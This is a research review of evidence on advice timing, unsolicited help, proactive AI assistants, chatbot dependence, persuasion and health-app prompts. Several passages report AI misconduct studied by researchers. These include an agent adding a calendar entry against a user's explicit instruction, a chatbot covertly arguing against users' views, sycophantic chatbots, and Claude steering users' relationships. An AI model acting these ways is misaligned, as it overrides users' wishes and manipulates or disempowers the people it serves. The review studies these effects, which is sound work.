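*Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* describes a cut of about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month that physicians found unhelpful. Prescribing did not change significantly afterward. In a survey for the same study, 55% of physicians admitted to dismissing alerts without reading them, so the removed alerts had probably had little influence. The prescribing data also showed no sign that the cut made the remaining alerts more effective.

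An alert can help if it appears at the right moment. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* compared prescribing for bacterial sinusitis before and after clinicians began to see an alert that the software had previously triggered without showing them. The share of patients who got the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30%. Other changes could have contributed, but supportive care for sinusitis, which the researchers tracked as a comparison, did not change significantly. Clinicians typically took seven seconds to acknowledge the alert.

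The hospital evidence favors selection. Scarcity has more support in the laboratory, where acceptance of advice was higher when some of it was withheld at random, both among Noti and Chen's participants and among self-rated financial experts. Neither experiment isolates the effect of scarcity, however. If scarcity makes each message more persuasive, an advisor can speak less and lose little total influence, or even gain some. If selection only removes messages that people were ignoring, the remaining ones are no more persuasive than before, but the advisor takes up less of people's time.

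How often clinicians accept an alert can be a misleading guide to whether it should be removed. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* notes that overriding an alert may be clinically justified. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some clinicians reported less fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them. They also complained of having to search for information that a good alert would have given them.

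Hospitals don't necessarily check whether their alerts help anyone. The managers and technical staff interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* said an alert counted as a success if it worked as designed and gave accurate information, regardless of whether clinicians accepted it or patients benefited. They agreed there were too many alerts and were reluctant to add more, but seldom retired old ones.

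## Experiments on advice that nobody asked for

None of the participants in the experiments on constant and selective advice had asked for advice, so those experiments can't show whether people mind getting it unasked. Testing that requires comparing people who request advice with people who receive the same advice unprompted. Most experiments close to this design record how people say they feel, and only some record what they decide.

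### Doing the opposite

People sometimes do the opposite of what unsolicited advice recommends. In *Reactance to Recommendations*, Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004) showed 130 students the taste scores and calorie counts of four granola bars. Bar C tasted better and had fewer calories than bar B, and bar A had the same advantages over bar D, so the only real choice was between A and C. The next page carried a recommendation for or against B or C, from either a health magazine, which students would regard as an expert, or a shopper at a taste test in a mall. The students then chose a bar.

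When the magazine recommended C, 70.6% of students chose it, but when the magazine advised against it, 92.9% did. The shopper's opinion of C made almost no difference (60.0% and 58.8%). Bailey and colleagues found that expertise usually makes advice more persuasive, but here only the expert provoked a backlash. Fitzsimons and Lehmann argue that people pay more attention to a credible source, so they find its disagreement more threatening.

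Experiments 2, 3 and 4 tested when the backlash occurs. In Experiment 2, 90 students chose among the same bars. Half expected that they might later receive the bar they chose, and half expected a bar picked at random. The 119 students in Experiment 3 and the 99 in Experiment 4 also filled in a questionnaire about how strongly they resist rules and pressure. Experiment 4 used small cars instead of bars, with advice from *Car and Driver* magazine.

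| Students | Chose the option when the expert recommended it | Chose it when the expert advised against it |
|---|---|---|
| Bars, first experiment | 70.6% | 92.9% |
| Bars, own choice counted | 65.2% | 95.0% |
| Bars, own choice didn't count | 75.0% | 44.4% |
| Bars, more resistant students | 53.3% | 79.3% |
| Bars, less resistant students | 62.5% | 35.7% |
| Cars, more resistant students | 47.1% | 92.0% |
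| Cars, less resistant students | 52.9% | about 52% |

Students defied the expert when they had a real choice and mostly followed the expert otherwise. Personality mattered about as much as having a real choice. In the third experiment, about 58% of all students chose bar C whether the magazine recommended it or advised against it, because the advice pushed the two groups in opposite directions and the effects cancelled out.

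The experiments measured choices rather than opinions about advice, although only one group in the second experiment expected a choice to have consequences. None of the students had asked for advice, so the experiments can't show that a request would have prevented the backlash. The expert also contradicted the facts on the page, which might annoy even people who had asked for advice. Because every student received a recommendation, it is unclear what they would have chosen without one.

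Fitzsimons and Lehmann inferred reactance from the choices and the questionnaire. Zhou and colleagues found that the two steps the theory predicts, a perceived threat followed by reactance, fit their data from 955 people better than the alternatives. But their evidence on advice came from prospective advisors, not recipients.

### Help that suggests you need it

Unrequested help can also upset people because it implies that they can't manage alone. Psychologists call this self-threat, a challenge to someone's sense of being capable and independent. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked 761 full-time workers in the United States to imagine preparing a presentation for a client. Some imagined asking ChatGPT for ideas, while others imagined ChatGPT offering help in a pop-up message. Two more groups read similar stories about a colleague called Taylor.

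The workers then rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence". Average self-threat was 2.83 when Taylor, the colleague, helped unasked and 1.83 when the worker had asked for help. For ChatGPT, the averages were 2.70 and 2.37. The increase was large for Taylor (about 0.8 standard deviations) and small for ChatGPT (about 0.24). The gap was smaller for ChatGPT because workers found its help more threatening than Taylor's even when they had asked for it.

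Workers were also less willing to accept ChatGPT's help when it was unrequested (4.91, compared with 5.43). This difference is hard to interpret, because people who imagine having just asked for help have already imagined wanting it. Self-threat probably explains only part of the difference. In Harari and Amir's model, willingness is 0.42 lower for each extra point of threat, so the extra 0.33 points from ChatGPT's unrequested help would account for a drop of about 0.14, roughly a quarter of the total.

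A second study, with 571 workers, tested whether it helps if the assistant asks before acting. One version of an imaginary PowerPoint assistant offered to draft some ideas and waited for an answer. Another announced that it had already drafted the presentation. Workers found both more threatening than an assistant that waited for a request, and the two did not differ significantly (2.93 for the offer and 2.84 for the finished draft). Harari and Amir conclude that a confirmation button may do little, because by then the user has already taken the offer as a comment on their ability. These results concern imagined help with a work task, and nobody actually accepted or refused any help.

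In *Hey Genie, You Got Me Thinking about My Menu Choices!*, Dubiel, Leiva and colleagues (2024) studied people's behavior as well as their attitudes. Thirty people each ordered three meals from a voice assistant called Food Genie, which a researcher secretly operated. During one order, the assistant made no comment on their choices. During another, it remarked that a dish was high in cholesterol and asked whether they would like to reconsider. During the third, it asked whether they wanted feedback before telling them that a dish was high in salt. Dubiel and colleagues call this feedback "solicited", although the assistant still spoke first.

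Both kinds of remark led people to listen to the menu again and reconsider their choices more often than no remark did. Their effects did not differ significantly. In interviews afterwards, however, 11 people preferred the assistant to ask first, nine saw no difference, and nobody preferred the unsolicited remark. One participant reacted by saying, "Who are you to be telling me that?"

Asking permission changed how people felt about the advice without detectably changing what they did. With only 30 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The remarks also came at different times, the unsolicited one straight after a dish and the other at the end of the order. The order without remarks always came first, so some of the extra reconsidering may have come from practice with the system.

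Food Genie came closer to normative guidance than anything else in these experiments. It told customers that a dish was high in salt, which is a fact, but it also asked them to reconsider, which implies that they ought to eat something else. In the interviews, 24 of the 30 participants valued the information as good for their well-being and 11 found it patronizing and unwelcome, so at least five must have felt both. People can resent advice and still value it, so complaints about an assistant don't show that its advice has failed.

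Permission may matter more as advice gets more personal. *Advise with Permission?* describes two studies that compared advice given with permission, volunteered without asking, and given after the recipient had declined it. In the first, people rated the advice they had declined as the worst and were least inclined to follow it. They were significantly more inclined to follow permitted advice than volunteered advice only when the task was highly personal. The second study, which did not use students, found stronger differences between permitted and volunteered advice. The studies measured ratings and intentions, not behavior, and a personal task isn't necessarily a moral one. Still, advice about how to live is usually personal, so it may matter more that an assistant asks before giving it than before suggesting a spreadsheet formula.

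### People who need help and don't ask

Waiting to be asked also has a drawback, because many people never ask. *Should AI Ask First?* (2026), a summary from the Technical University of Munich, describes an experiment in which 81 people watched a 14-minute video about Bayes' theorem with an AI mentor beside it. For some, the mentor answered only when asked. For others, it also started short exchanges at natural breaks, such as the beginning of a chapter, unless the learner had recently talked to it.

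When the mentor waited for learners to start, 31.8% never used it, compared with 8.1% who never responded when it spoke first. The average number of messages rose from 2.89 to 10.51, although some of that increase was almost automatic, since the mentor's questions gave people something to answer. The conversations also went deeper and covered more topics. But the learners who got prompts did not learn significantly more, and they felt they had less choice and control.

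The earlier arithmetic on total influence assumed that each extra consultation has some effect on a decision. In TUM's experiment, having the mentor speak first more than tripled the number of messages but produced no clear gain on a test taken the same day. With 81 people, the experiment could have missed a modest gain.

People sometimes want advice but are reluctant to ask for it. Paik (2014) found that graduate students disliked asking because of how it might make them look, and that unsolicited advice threatened people's self-image less when they wanted it. Whether people want advice may therefore matter as much as whether they asked for it, and is much harder for an assistant to know.

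In *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026) tried to detect when people were struggling. Their 32 participants answered general-knowledge questions, such as how a turbocharger works, while a program tracked their mouse movements and the electrical activity of their skin. When these suggested that someone was struggling, the program offered an explanation, which the person could accept or decline. In interviews, 30 of the 32 said the offers hadn't disrupted them. Twenty-two favored help that the system started, and three wanted more control over when it appeared.

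Some participants began to wait for help. One kept expecting an offer that never came, and another felt frustrated for the same reason. A third described relaxing during a later round: "I was chilling because I knew the AI would help me anyway". The assistant affected these people before it had given any advice, much as Noti and Chen's participants began to imitate an algorithm before seeing its next estimate. The evidence is a few interview comments, though, and Liu and colleagues did not measure how long people waited or whether they tried less hard. They also had no group that got help only on request, so the 22 were not choosing between two systems they had tried.

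Students in a survey welcomed unprompted help with more reservations. *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked 330 secondary school students in China what an AI mathematics tutor should do if it could tell that they were stuck. About half (52.4%) wanted small hints first and more help if needed, and another 20.3% welcomed reminders or assistance. Another 24.2% wanted help only when they asked, and 3.0% rejected intervention altogether.

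Whether students welcomed the tutor's interventions depended on what they were about. While 73.7% wanted help when stuck halfway through a problem, only 23.0% wanted it when they were distracted. Similarly, 74.5% would let the tutor use their working steps, but only 34.8% would let it use data on whether they were paying attention. The students were describing a tutor they had never used, but their answers suggest that students who welcome help with a task, such as an explanation of algebra, may not welcome something closer to guidance about conduct, such as a reminder to concentrate.

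### The right moment

The most direct evidence on timing comes from the same general-knowledge experiment. Liu and colleagues compared offers of advice made when a person seemed to be struggling with offers made at deliberately wrong moments and at random ones. Each person had 20 questions with each kind of timing, and the number of offers did not differ significantly between the three. People accepted 68% of the well-timed offers, 39% of the mistimed ones and 44% of the random ones. They answered 62% of questions correctly with good timing, 51% with bad timing and 55% with random timing.

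These are participants' actual answers to real questions, so timing changed what people did as well as what they thought of the assistant. The results don't show that good timing made each explanation more persuasive. A person who is stuck has more use for an explanation than one who already knows the answer, and 27 of the participants said that their confidence in their own answer determined whether they accepted help. Much of the benefit probably came from choosing the right questions to help with, as it did for Noti and Chen's trained program.

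Poorly chosen suggestions may go unread. *AToM CoWriter* (Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues, 2026) describes a story-writing assistant that prepared suggestions whenever the writer stopped typing for 20 seconds and announced them with a small notification instead of a pop-up. Ten engineers tried two versions. They opened 7.4% of the suggestions in the text when the assistant relied only on what they had written, and 20.5% when it also used their typing and cursor movements to infer what they were trying to do. The difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for testing several measures.

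The engineers could ignore a small notification, whereas Fitzsimons and Lehmann's students had to read the expert's opinion just before choosing. This may be why the writers complained of meddling but had little to rebel against. An assistant can also send many suggestions and have almost no influence, because unopened suggestions get zero weight.

Yoshida and colleagues hypothesize that people find unrequested suggestions easier to discard because they put no effort into getting them. This extends Gino's sunk-cost explanation for paid advice from money to effort. If so, the same idea would carry less weight when an assistant volunteers it than when the user has written a careful request for it. In a separate comparison, 11 engineers did not feel significantly less ownership of their stories when the assistant volunteered ideas than when they had to ask.

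People may also prefer to receive help later. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) asked 30 students and professionals to judge scenarios involving AI agents. Participants said they would accept correct help only 26.7% of the time when it competed with their ongoing work. They would accept help 97.8% of the time when the agent prepared it while they were away, even though it would need correcting the next morning. When immediate help required only ten minutes of review and conflicted with no deadline, they still preferred it later 64.4% of the time. These stated preferences about help with tasks suggest that an assistant could work constantly but interrupt rarely.

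### After a bad intervention

Oh and colleagues also had participants read logs of an agent's behavior over a simulated week and rate their trust in it on a five-point scale. In one log, a language student tells the agent to always get confirmation before adding anything to the calendar. The agent asks first on the second day, but on the fourth it adds a review session without asking. The session is useful and doesn't conflict with anything.

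Trust fell by 1.86 points on average when the agent went from respecting the user's wishes to overstepping them, but rose by only 1.27 when it changed back. When the agent behaved well, overstepped and then behaved well again, trust went from 4.43 at the start to 3.43 at the end. Participants didn't object to the last intervention, which they rated 4.71 for appropriateness, but they still held the earlier one against the agent.

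The participants were judging someone else's assistant, so their ratings don't show that they would have stopped taking its advice. The agent in this log also broke an explicit instruction, which is worse than speaking without being asked. A badly judged opinion, which the user can dismiss, may not reduce trust as much as an unauthorized change to a calendar.

If trust does fall this way, the effect on an assistant that intervenes often depends on how trust recovers. Suppose that 2% of an assistant's interventions are misjudged. The user sees a mistake about every seven weeks at one intervention a day, and every five days at ten a day. If each good intervention restores a little trust, the two assistants should fare equally well, because both make 49 good interventions for every bad one. If recovery takes time regardless of how much the assistant does, the busier one may lose trust faster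 than it can regain it. One participant believed that an agent would have to behave well "for a long time" after a single wrong action. The simulated week doesn't show whether good behavior or time restores trust, because good behavior accumulated as time passed.

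## Studies that follow chatbot users over time

Participants in Oh and colleagues' study judged an assistant from the log of a simulated week. In other studies, people talked to real chatbots for five days to eight weeks, so researchers can examine whether an advisor's influence grows with continued use.

A direct test would randomly assign some people a chatbot they could consult at any time and others one they could consult once a week. None of the main trials did this. Most gave all their chatbot users the same schedule and randomized something else, such as the chatbot's manner, its memory or the topic of conversation. These trials provide good evidence about the effects of those differences but weaker evidence about the effects of repeated use, because people's answers can change over several weeks for other reasons. For example, people get used to the questionnaires, and a later topic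 may suit a chatbot better than an earlier one.

### Five days of relationship advice

Researchers at Google DeepMind ran the trial that most resembles everyday personal advice. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day, five days in a row. Each day had a set topic, such as personal boundaries or how to repair a strained relationship. The researchers randomized whether the chatbot received no information about the person, summaries of the person's earlier conversations, or a profile based on a long questionnaire.

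With all three versions, people reported taking slightly more of the chatbot's advice after each session. The rise was 0.08 standard deviations (a measure of how much answers vary) per session, or about 0.3 over the four days after the first. Ratings of the chatbot's competence rose by 0.15 per session and feelings of closeness by 0.19. People did not rate its responses as any more or less appropriate over time, so they may have been warming to the chatbot rather than getting better answers.

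A few lines of instructions to the chatbot may have mattered as much as those four days. After the first session, people whose chatbot would later receive summaries reported advice uptake 0.35 standard deviations lower than people whose chatbot was given no information about them. No conversations had been summarized yet, so the two chatbots differed only in their instructions, which told one of them to tailor its answers to the person.

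The trial didn't compare one session with five, so it's unclear whether the extra sessions caused the daily rise. The analysis also covers only people who finished all five sessions. About one in ten of those who completed the first session dropped out, and they may have been the people who liked the advice least.

After five days in the trial, people whose chatbot either knew nothing about them or remembered their earlier conversations had also become less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. People whose chatbot had the questionnaire profile remained as comfortable as before asking friends and experts. Akbulut and colleagues speculate that a chatbot drawing on a large bank of personal data seems more like a machine, so people are less inclined to use it in place of a human advisor. If they are right, whether a constantly available advisor displaces human ones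 may depend on fairly small details of its design.

### A growing wish to ask

A 28-day trial run with OpenAI measured more directly whom people want to talk to. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned people to type or speak, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. At the start and the end, participants said whether they would choose to discuss a personal issue with an AI and whether they would choose to discuss one with a human, and they could say yes to both. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 981 people.

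| Topic of daily conversations | Would choose an AI, start | Would choose an AI, end | Would choose a human, start | Would choose a human, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

People who discussed impersonal topics with ChatGPT for four weeks hardly changed their preferences. Regular contact alone therefore doesn't seem to make people want to confide in a chatbot, but a little personal conversation may be enough. Among people who could talk about anything, only 9.6% of conversations were mainly about emotional support, compared with 43.1% in the personal group, yet the share who would choose an AI rose almost as much.

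At the start, 31.6% of the personal group would already have chosen an AI, compared with 20.2% of the impersonal group, a wide gap for groups formed at random. One possible reason is that the researchers analyzed only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, leaving out those who missed too many daily tasks or sent too few messages. The shift towards AI in the personal and open groups remained after Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's first answers. But these are survey answers, and nobody checked whom the participants later confided in.

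In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026), most of the same researchers use this trial to argue that constant availability is part of the cause. People often need support late at night or just after a quarrel, when their friends are asleep or busy. A chatbot answers at once, the answer is better than they expected, and they turn to it again. The researchers call this path dependence, meaning that making a choice once makes people more likely to repeat it. The argument is plausible, but everyone in the trial could use ChatGPT, so the differences between the groups come from the topic, not availability.

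The change may also happen after a single conversation instead of building up. In two shorter experiments by Shi and colleagues, 944 people spent five minutes telling either an AI or a human stranger about an emotional experience. The researchers assigned partners at random, regardless of people's preferences. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to the stranger. Disappointment with the strangers may explain part of this gap, since people who had wanted a human said they received less emotional support from the stranger than they had expected.

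In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) compared single and repeated chatbot conversations among 3,534 adults in the United Kingdom. In one trial, 2,028 people talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later. Both groups came from the same pool, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials.

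Within each trial, they randomized how friendly the chatbot was. They found a pattern in the model's internal activity that was associated with friendly behavior, then added or subtracted fixed amounts of it. At −1 the chatbot was cold and formal, at 0 it behaved as usual, and at +1 it expressed emotion and claimed to have had experiences. The "dose" in their dose-response curve is this friendliness setting, not the number of conversations.

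At a setting of +0.5, people found the chatbot most engaging, became most attached to it and most wanted AI companionship in future, but at +1 it put some of them off. The chatbot's manner can therefore affect how much people want to return, even when they all talk to it equally often.

Over the month, how much people liked the chatbot and how much they wanted it diverged. In the first conversation, people rated the friendly chatbots (those with settings above 0) 11 points more engaging than the unfriendly ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Yet people's sadness when conversations ended grew by an average of 1.9 points a week, mostly because of a jump in the final week, when they were about to lose access. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had talked to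 it once.

Using a friendly chatbot for a month also made people want AI companionship more than using an unfriendly one did, by 5.8 points. In the single-conversation trial, friendliness had no detectable effect on this desire. Repeated use may explain the difference, but the effect of the single conversation may also have faded, because people in that trial answered a month after talking to the chatbot.

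About 23% of people in the four-week trial came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a signal of dependence. Another 45% came to both want and like it more. The friendly chatbots had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health.

Flattery has a similar effect on people's wish to ask for advice. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 people in the United States for three weeks. The researchers randomly gave each person a chatbot that agreed with them, a neutral chatbot, a chatbot that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot talked to it every other day about topics such as a career decision or a personal habit.

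People still preferred to take personal problems to close friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those with the agreeable chatbot than among those with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and lasted for the three weeks. It comes from flattery, not access, because both groups talked to their chatbots on the same schedule. People with the agreeable chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with others.

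People evidently don't always feel closer to an advisor the longer they use it. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants felt slightly more understood by the agreeable and neutral chatbots as the weeks passed, while Kirk and colleagues' participants felt less understood each week, whatever the chatbot's manner. These results may not conflict, because half of Kirk and colleagues' participants discussed politics instead of their own lives, and the questions differed.

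### Following the advice

Asking a chatbot more often raises its total influence even if the user gives each answer no more weight than before. The trials contain a good deal of evidence that people come to want a chatbot's advice more, but much less that they follow it more.

In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, people were more willing to act on advice from the agreeable chatbot than from the neutral one, but their willingness did not grow over the three weeks. They preferred the agreeable chatbot as an advisor mainly because they felt understood, which statistically accounted for 59% of the difference. Greater certainty about their own views did not explain the preference.

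In Kirk and colleagues' trial, ratings of the chatbot's helpfulness stayed about level over the month, but a gap in reliance on it widened. In the first week, people who discussed emotional matters scored 7.2 points higher on the reliance measure than people who discussed politics, and by the fourth week they scored 10.1 points higher. This doesn't establish that they became more likely to follow the chatbot's advice, because the measure combines acting on its advice with wanting to discuss problems with it, and the second could account for all of the widening.

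That leaves Akbulut and colleagues' small daily rise as the main sign that the advice itself became more influential, and that rise is self-reported. The study's one behavioral test counted how many impossible uses for a household object people accepted from an AI. The researchers ran it only after the last session, so it can't show whether acceptance had grown.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, recorded people's decisions over a series of conversations, though all in one sitting. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, one at a time, and answered each again. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for. One version had a record of always being right, and another had a record of always being wrong. Some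 participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did.

With this feedback, participants followed the chatbot with the perfect record 67% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so a good record gave the chatbot no advantage. Participants' reliance tended to be high from the start. It dropped when feedback showed that a chatbot's advice was bad, but it didn't rise as a good chatbot built up a record of correct advice.

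If everyday advice works the same way, a chatbot's influence per question may be near its peak in the first week. Influence fell in the experiment because participants saw the right answers, and people who receive normative advice seldom get that kind of correction.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

The longest trial gives the clearest evidence against a steady build-up of influence. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. The second and third used an ordinary chatbot, and the third then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

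Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much, which is equivalent to 21 percentage points.

The covert chatbot could argue only when its subject came up, and most people probably don't discuss economic policy with a chatbot very often. It presumably also had to argue mildly to avoid being noticed. Eight weeks of access may therefore have contained very little argument, so the result doesn't show that repeated argument has little effect. An advisor who is always available has many chances to speak, but perhaps few on any one subject. The open conversation also came after the weeks of ordinary use, so its effect had less time to fade.

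Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion to democracies, because those experiments assign people to persuasive conversations, whereas a chatbot can't force its users into one. This reasoning applies less to proactive assistants, which can raise a subject themselves. Users could still ignore them, as the writers in Yoshida and colleagues' study ignored most of the suggestions they received.

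A shift of 1 percentage point could still matter if it reached enough people. Among a million users, it would change 10,000 answers, and the same chatbot could argue about many subjects at once. Covert advice might also work better on questions where people have no settled view. Yaniv's students gave advice more weight when they knew less, and the chatbot in this trial always argued against an opinion the person already held.

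### How quickly persuasion fades

Even a very persuasive conversation has little effect on people's opinions some months later. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and human persuaders, including champion debaters, try to change people's minds about British policies. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. The researchers contacted everyone five to ten months later, and 2,782 people rated their opinions again. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

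The effect on behavior faded too. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI, a professional fundraiser or a chatbot that discussed something else. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence. When the researchers gave people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on donations.

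In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), people kept between 36% and 42% of the opinion change one month after a conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. If people kept 40% of the remaining change each month, about 0.01% would be left after ten months. In the later experiments, however, roughly a seventh of the effect remained after a typical gap of ten months.

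Persuasion therefore seems to fade quickly at first and slowly afterwards, rather than at the constant rate assumed in the simple build-up model. The comparison is rough, because the two sets of experiments used different AI systems. A slow final phase would increase the influence of an advisor that people consult repeatedly, since each new conversation could add to the remaining effect of earlier ones.

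Suppose a conversation moves someone 12.9 points, and 40% of that effect remains a month later, when they have a second conversation on the same subject. If the second conversation is as effective as the first, the total effect rises to about 18 points. If it only restores what had faded, the total returns to 12.9. Hackenburg and colleagues say future experiments should test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. Constant availability would make repeated conversations easier.

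### Records of real conversations

Unlike trial participants, who talk to a chatbot because researchers ask them to, ordinary users decide when to consult one, and a few do so almost constantly. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where some of the researchers work.

Sharma and colleagues looked for three risks. A conversation could give the user false beliefs, lead them to leave moral judgments to the AI, or lead them to hand over actions that should express their own values, such as writing an apology. The researchers call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what the user went on to believe or do.

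Even the most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The risks were more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health, where people are especially likely to want guidance on what they should do. In some of these conversations, Claude declared people in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship.

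Some users asked the chatbot to write romantic messages word for word, in conversations of 50 to 100 or more exchanges. They appeared to use the messages with little or no change and came straight back for the next one. They gave nearly full weight to dozens of pieces of advice, so the chatbot's total influence on the relationship must have been large. Some people who sent AI-drafted messages later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

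A low rate per conversation can also become a substantial risk for a frequent user. At one severe case per thousand conversations, a person who had one conversation a day would encounter a severe case about every three years, and a person who had ten a day, about every three months. The real pattern is surely less even, because a vulnerable person may have many such conversations while most users have none.

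Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. The data come from conversations on which users chose to leave feedback, and Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the trend to any one cause. Anthropic released new models around the same time, different kinds of users may have begun to leave feedback, and people may have come to trust AI more. Availability alone is a poor explanation, because people could already consult Claude at any time when the period began. Users rated the riskier conversations more favorably than average, so a company that relied on ratings might not notice the problem.

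Conversation records can't show whether availability caused any of this. Everyone in them had a chatbot at hand, so they include no comparison group of people who could ask only once a week or who asked a sister instead. Causation could also run the other way, since a crisis may lead people to talk to a chatbot more. And the researchers examined each conversation separately to protect privacy, so a person who asked Claude for advice every day for a year would appear as 365 unrelated conversations.

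## Trials of health prompts, continuous monitoring and always-on coaching

Health apps let researchers test cause and effect more directly than conversation records do, because an app can send advice at randomly chosen moments and nothing at others. Some trials of these apps last six months or more, and many record behavior, such as step counts. The apps send advice without being asked, although people have usually signed up to receive it.

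### Randomizing every prompt

In an ordinary trial, researchers draw lots once for each person, who then gets either the treatment or the alternative. In a micro-randomized trial, they repeat the draw many times for the same person, each time to settle whether to send a prompt at that moment. Qian, Walton and colleagues (2021), in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*, explain the method using HeartSteps, an app that encouraged sedentary adults to walk more:

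1. The researchers chose decision points, which are moments when a prompt might help. HeartSteps had five a day, around the two commutes, lunch, mid-afternoon and after dinner, and each participant set the exact times.
2. At each decision point, the app checked whether a suggestion would make sense. It sent nothing if the phone's sensors indicated that the person was driving or already walking, or if the person had switched suggestions off for a few hours.
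3. Otherwise, the app drew lots. There was a 30% chance of a suggestion to walk for two to five minutes, a 30% chance of a suggestion to break up sitting with a minute or two of movement, and a 40% chance of nothing.
4. A wristband counted the person's steps over the next 30 minutes.
5. The researchers compared the half-hours after a suggestion with the half-hours after silence.

Someone might walk on a given afternoon because the sun is out or a meeting ended early. Over many random draws, such reasons come up about equally often with and without a suggestion, so a consistent difference in walking must come from the suggestion. The method also gets a lot of data from few people. *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018) counts 7,770 chances to randomize a suggestion among 37 HeartSteps participants, who each had five decision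 points a day for 42 days.

The researchers chose a 30-minute window because people might not have had time to act on a suggestion within five or 15 minutes, while over an hour, ordinary variation in walking could have hidden the effect of a brief stretch. They wanted people to see two suggestions a day, which they thought would limit burden and habituation. In pilot tests, about one a day went unseen because the phone was in a bag or coat pocket, so they sent an average of three.

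The method isolates the effect of one more suggestion on a person who already gets about three a day. Suppose a woman takes 250 steps in half-hours without a suggestion and 285 in half-hours with one. The estimated effect is 35 steps per suggestion. If using the app also made her walk more all day, both figures would be higher, but the difference would still be 35. If a suggestion led her to take a walk after lunch and she then skipped her usual evening walk, the estimate would include the extra steps after lunch but not the steps lost in the evening. Qian and colleagues warn about this kind of compensation.

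A micro-randomized trial therefore measures roughly the influence of one piece of advice. To measure total influence, researchers have to assign people to different schedules for the whole trial. BariFit, a 120-day trial of support for people after weight-loss surgery, did this with its step goals. Some participants got a goal by text message every morning, and others had about one day a week without a goal.

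### An early gain in steps

The first HeartSteps trial, now about a decade old, ran for six weeks with 44 adults. On average, a suggestion added 35 steps to the 253 that people typically took in half an hour, a 14% increase that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Suggestions to walk added 59 steps, or 24%, while suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect.

The effects behind these averages declined steeply over the six weeks. At the start of the trial, a suggestion of either kind added 167 steps (66%), and a suggestion to walk added 271 (107%), roughly doubling the number of steps people took. Since the overall average was only 35, suggestions must have added fewer than 35 steps for part of the trial, and perhaps none. Three suggestions a day therefore added about 500 steps daily at the start and about 105 on average.

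Habituation would produce this decline, but so would the app's success in changing people's habits. If people had learned to take a walk after lunch without a reminder, their step counts would also have risen in the half-hours without suggestions, shrinking the difference. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know whether total daily steps stayed up, ideally compared with people who never had the app.

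*Daily motivational text messages to promote physical activity* reports a micro-randomized trial with students in which motivational texts may have increased steps, but this effect decreased over time, as it did in HeartSteps.

### More app use without more walking

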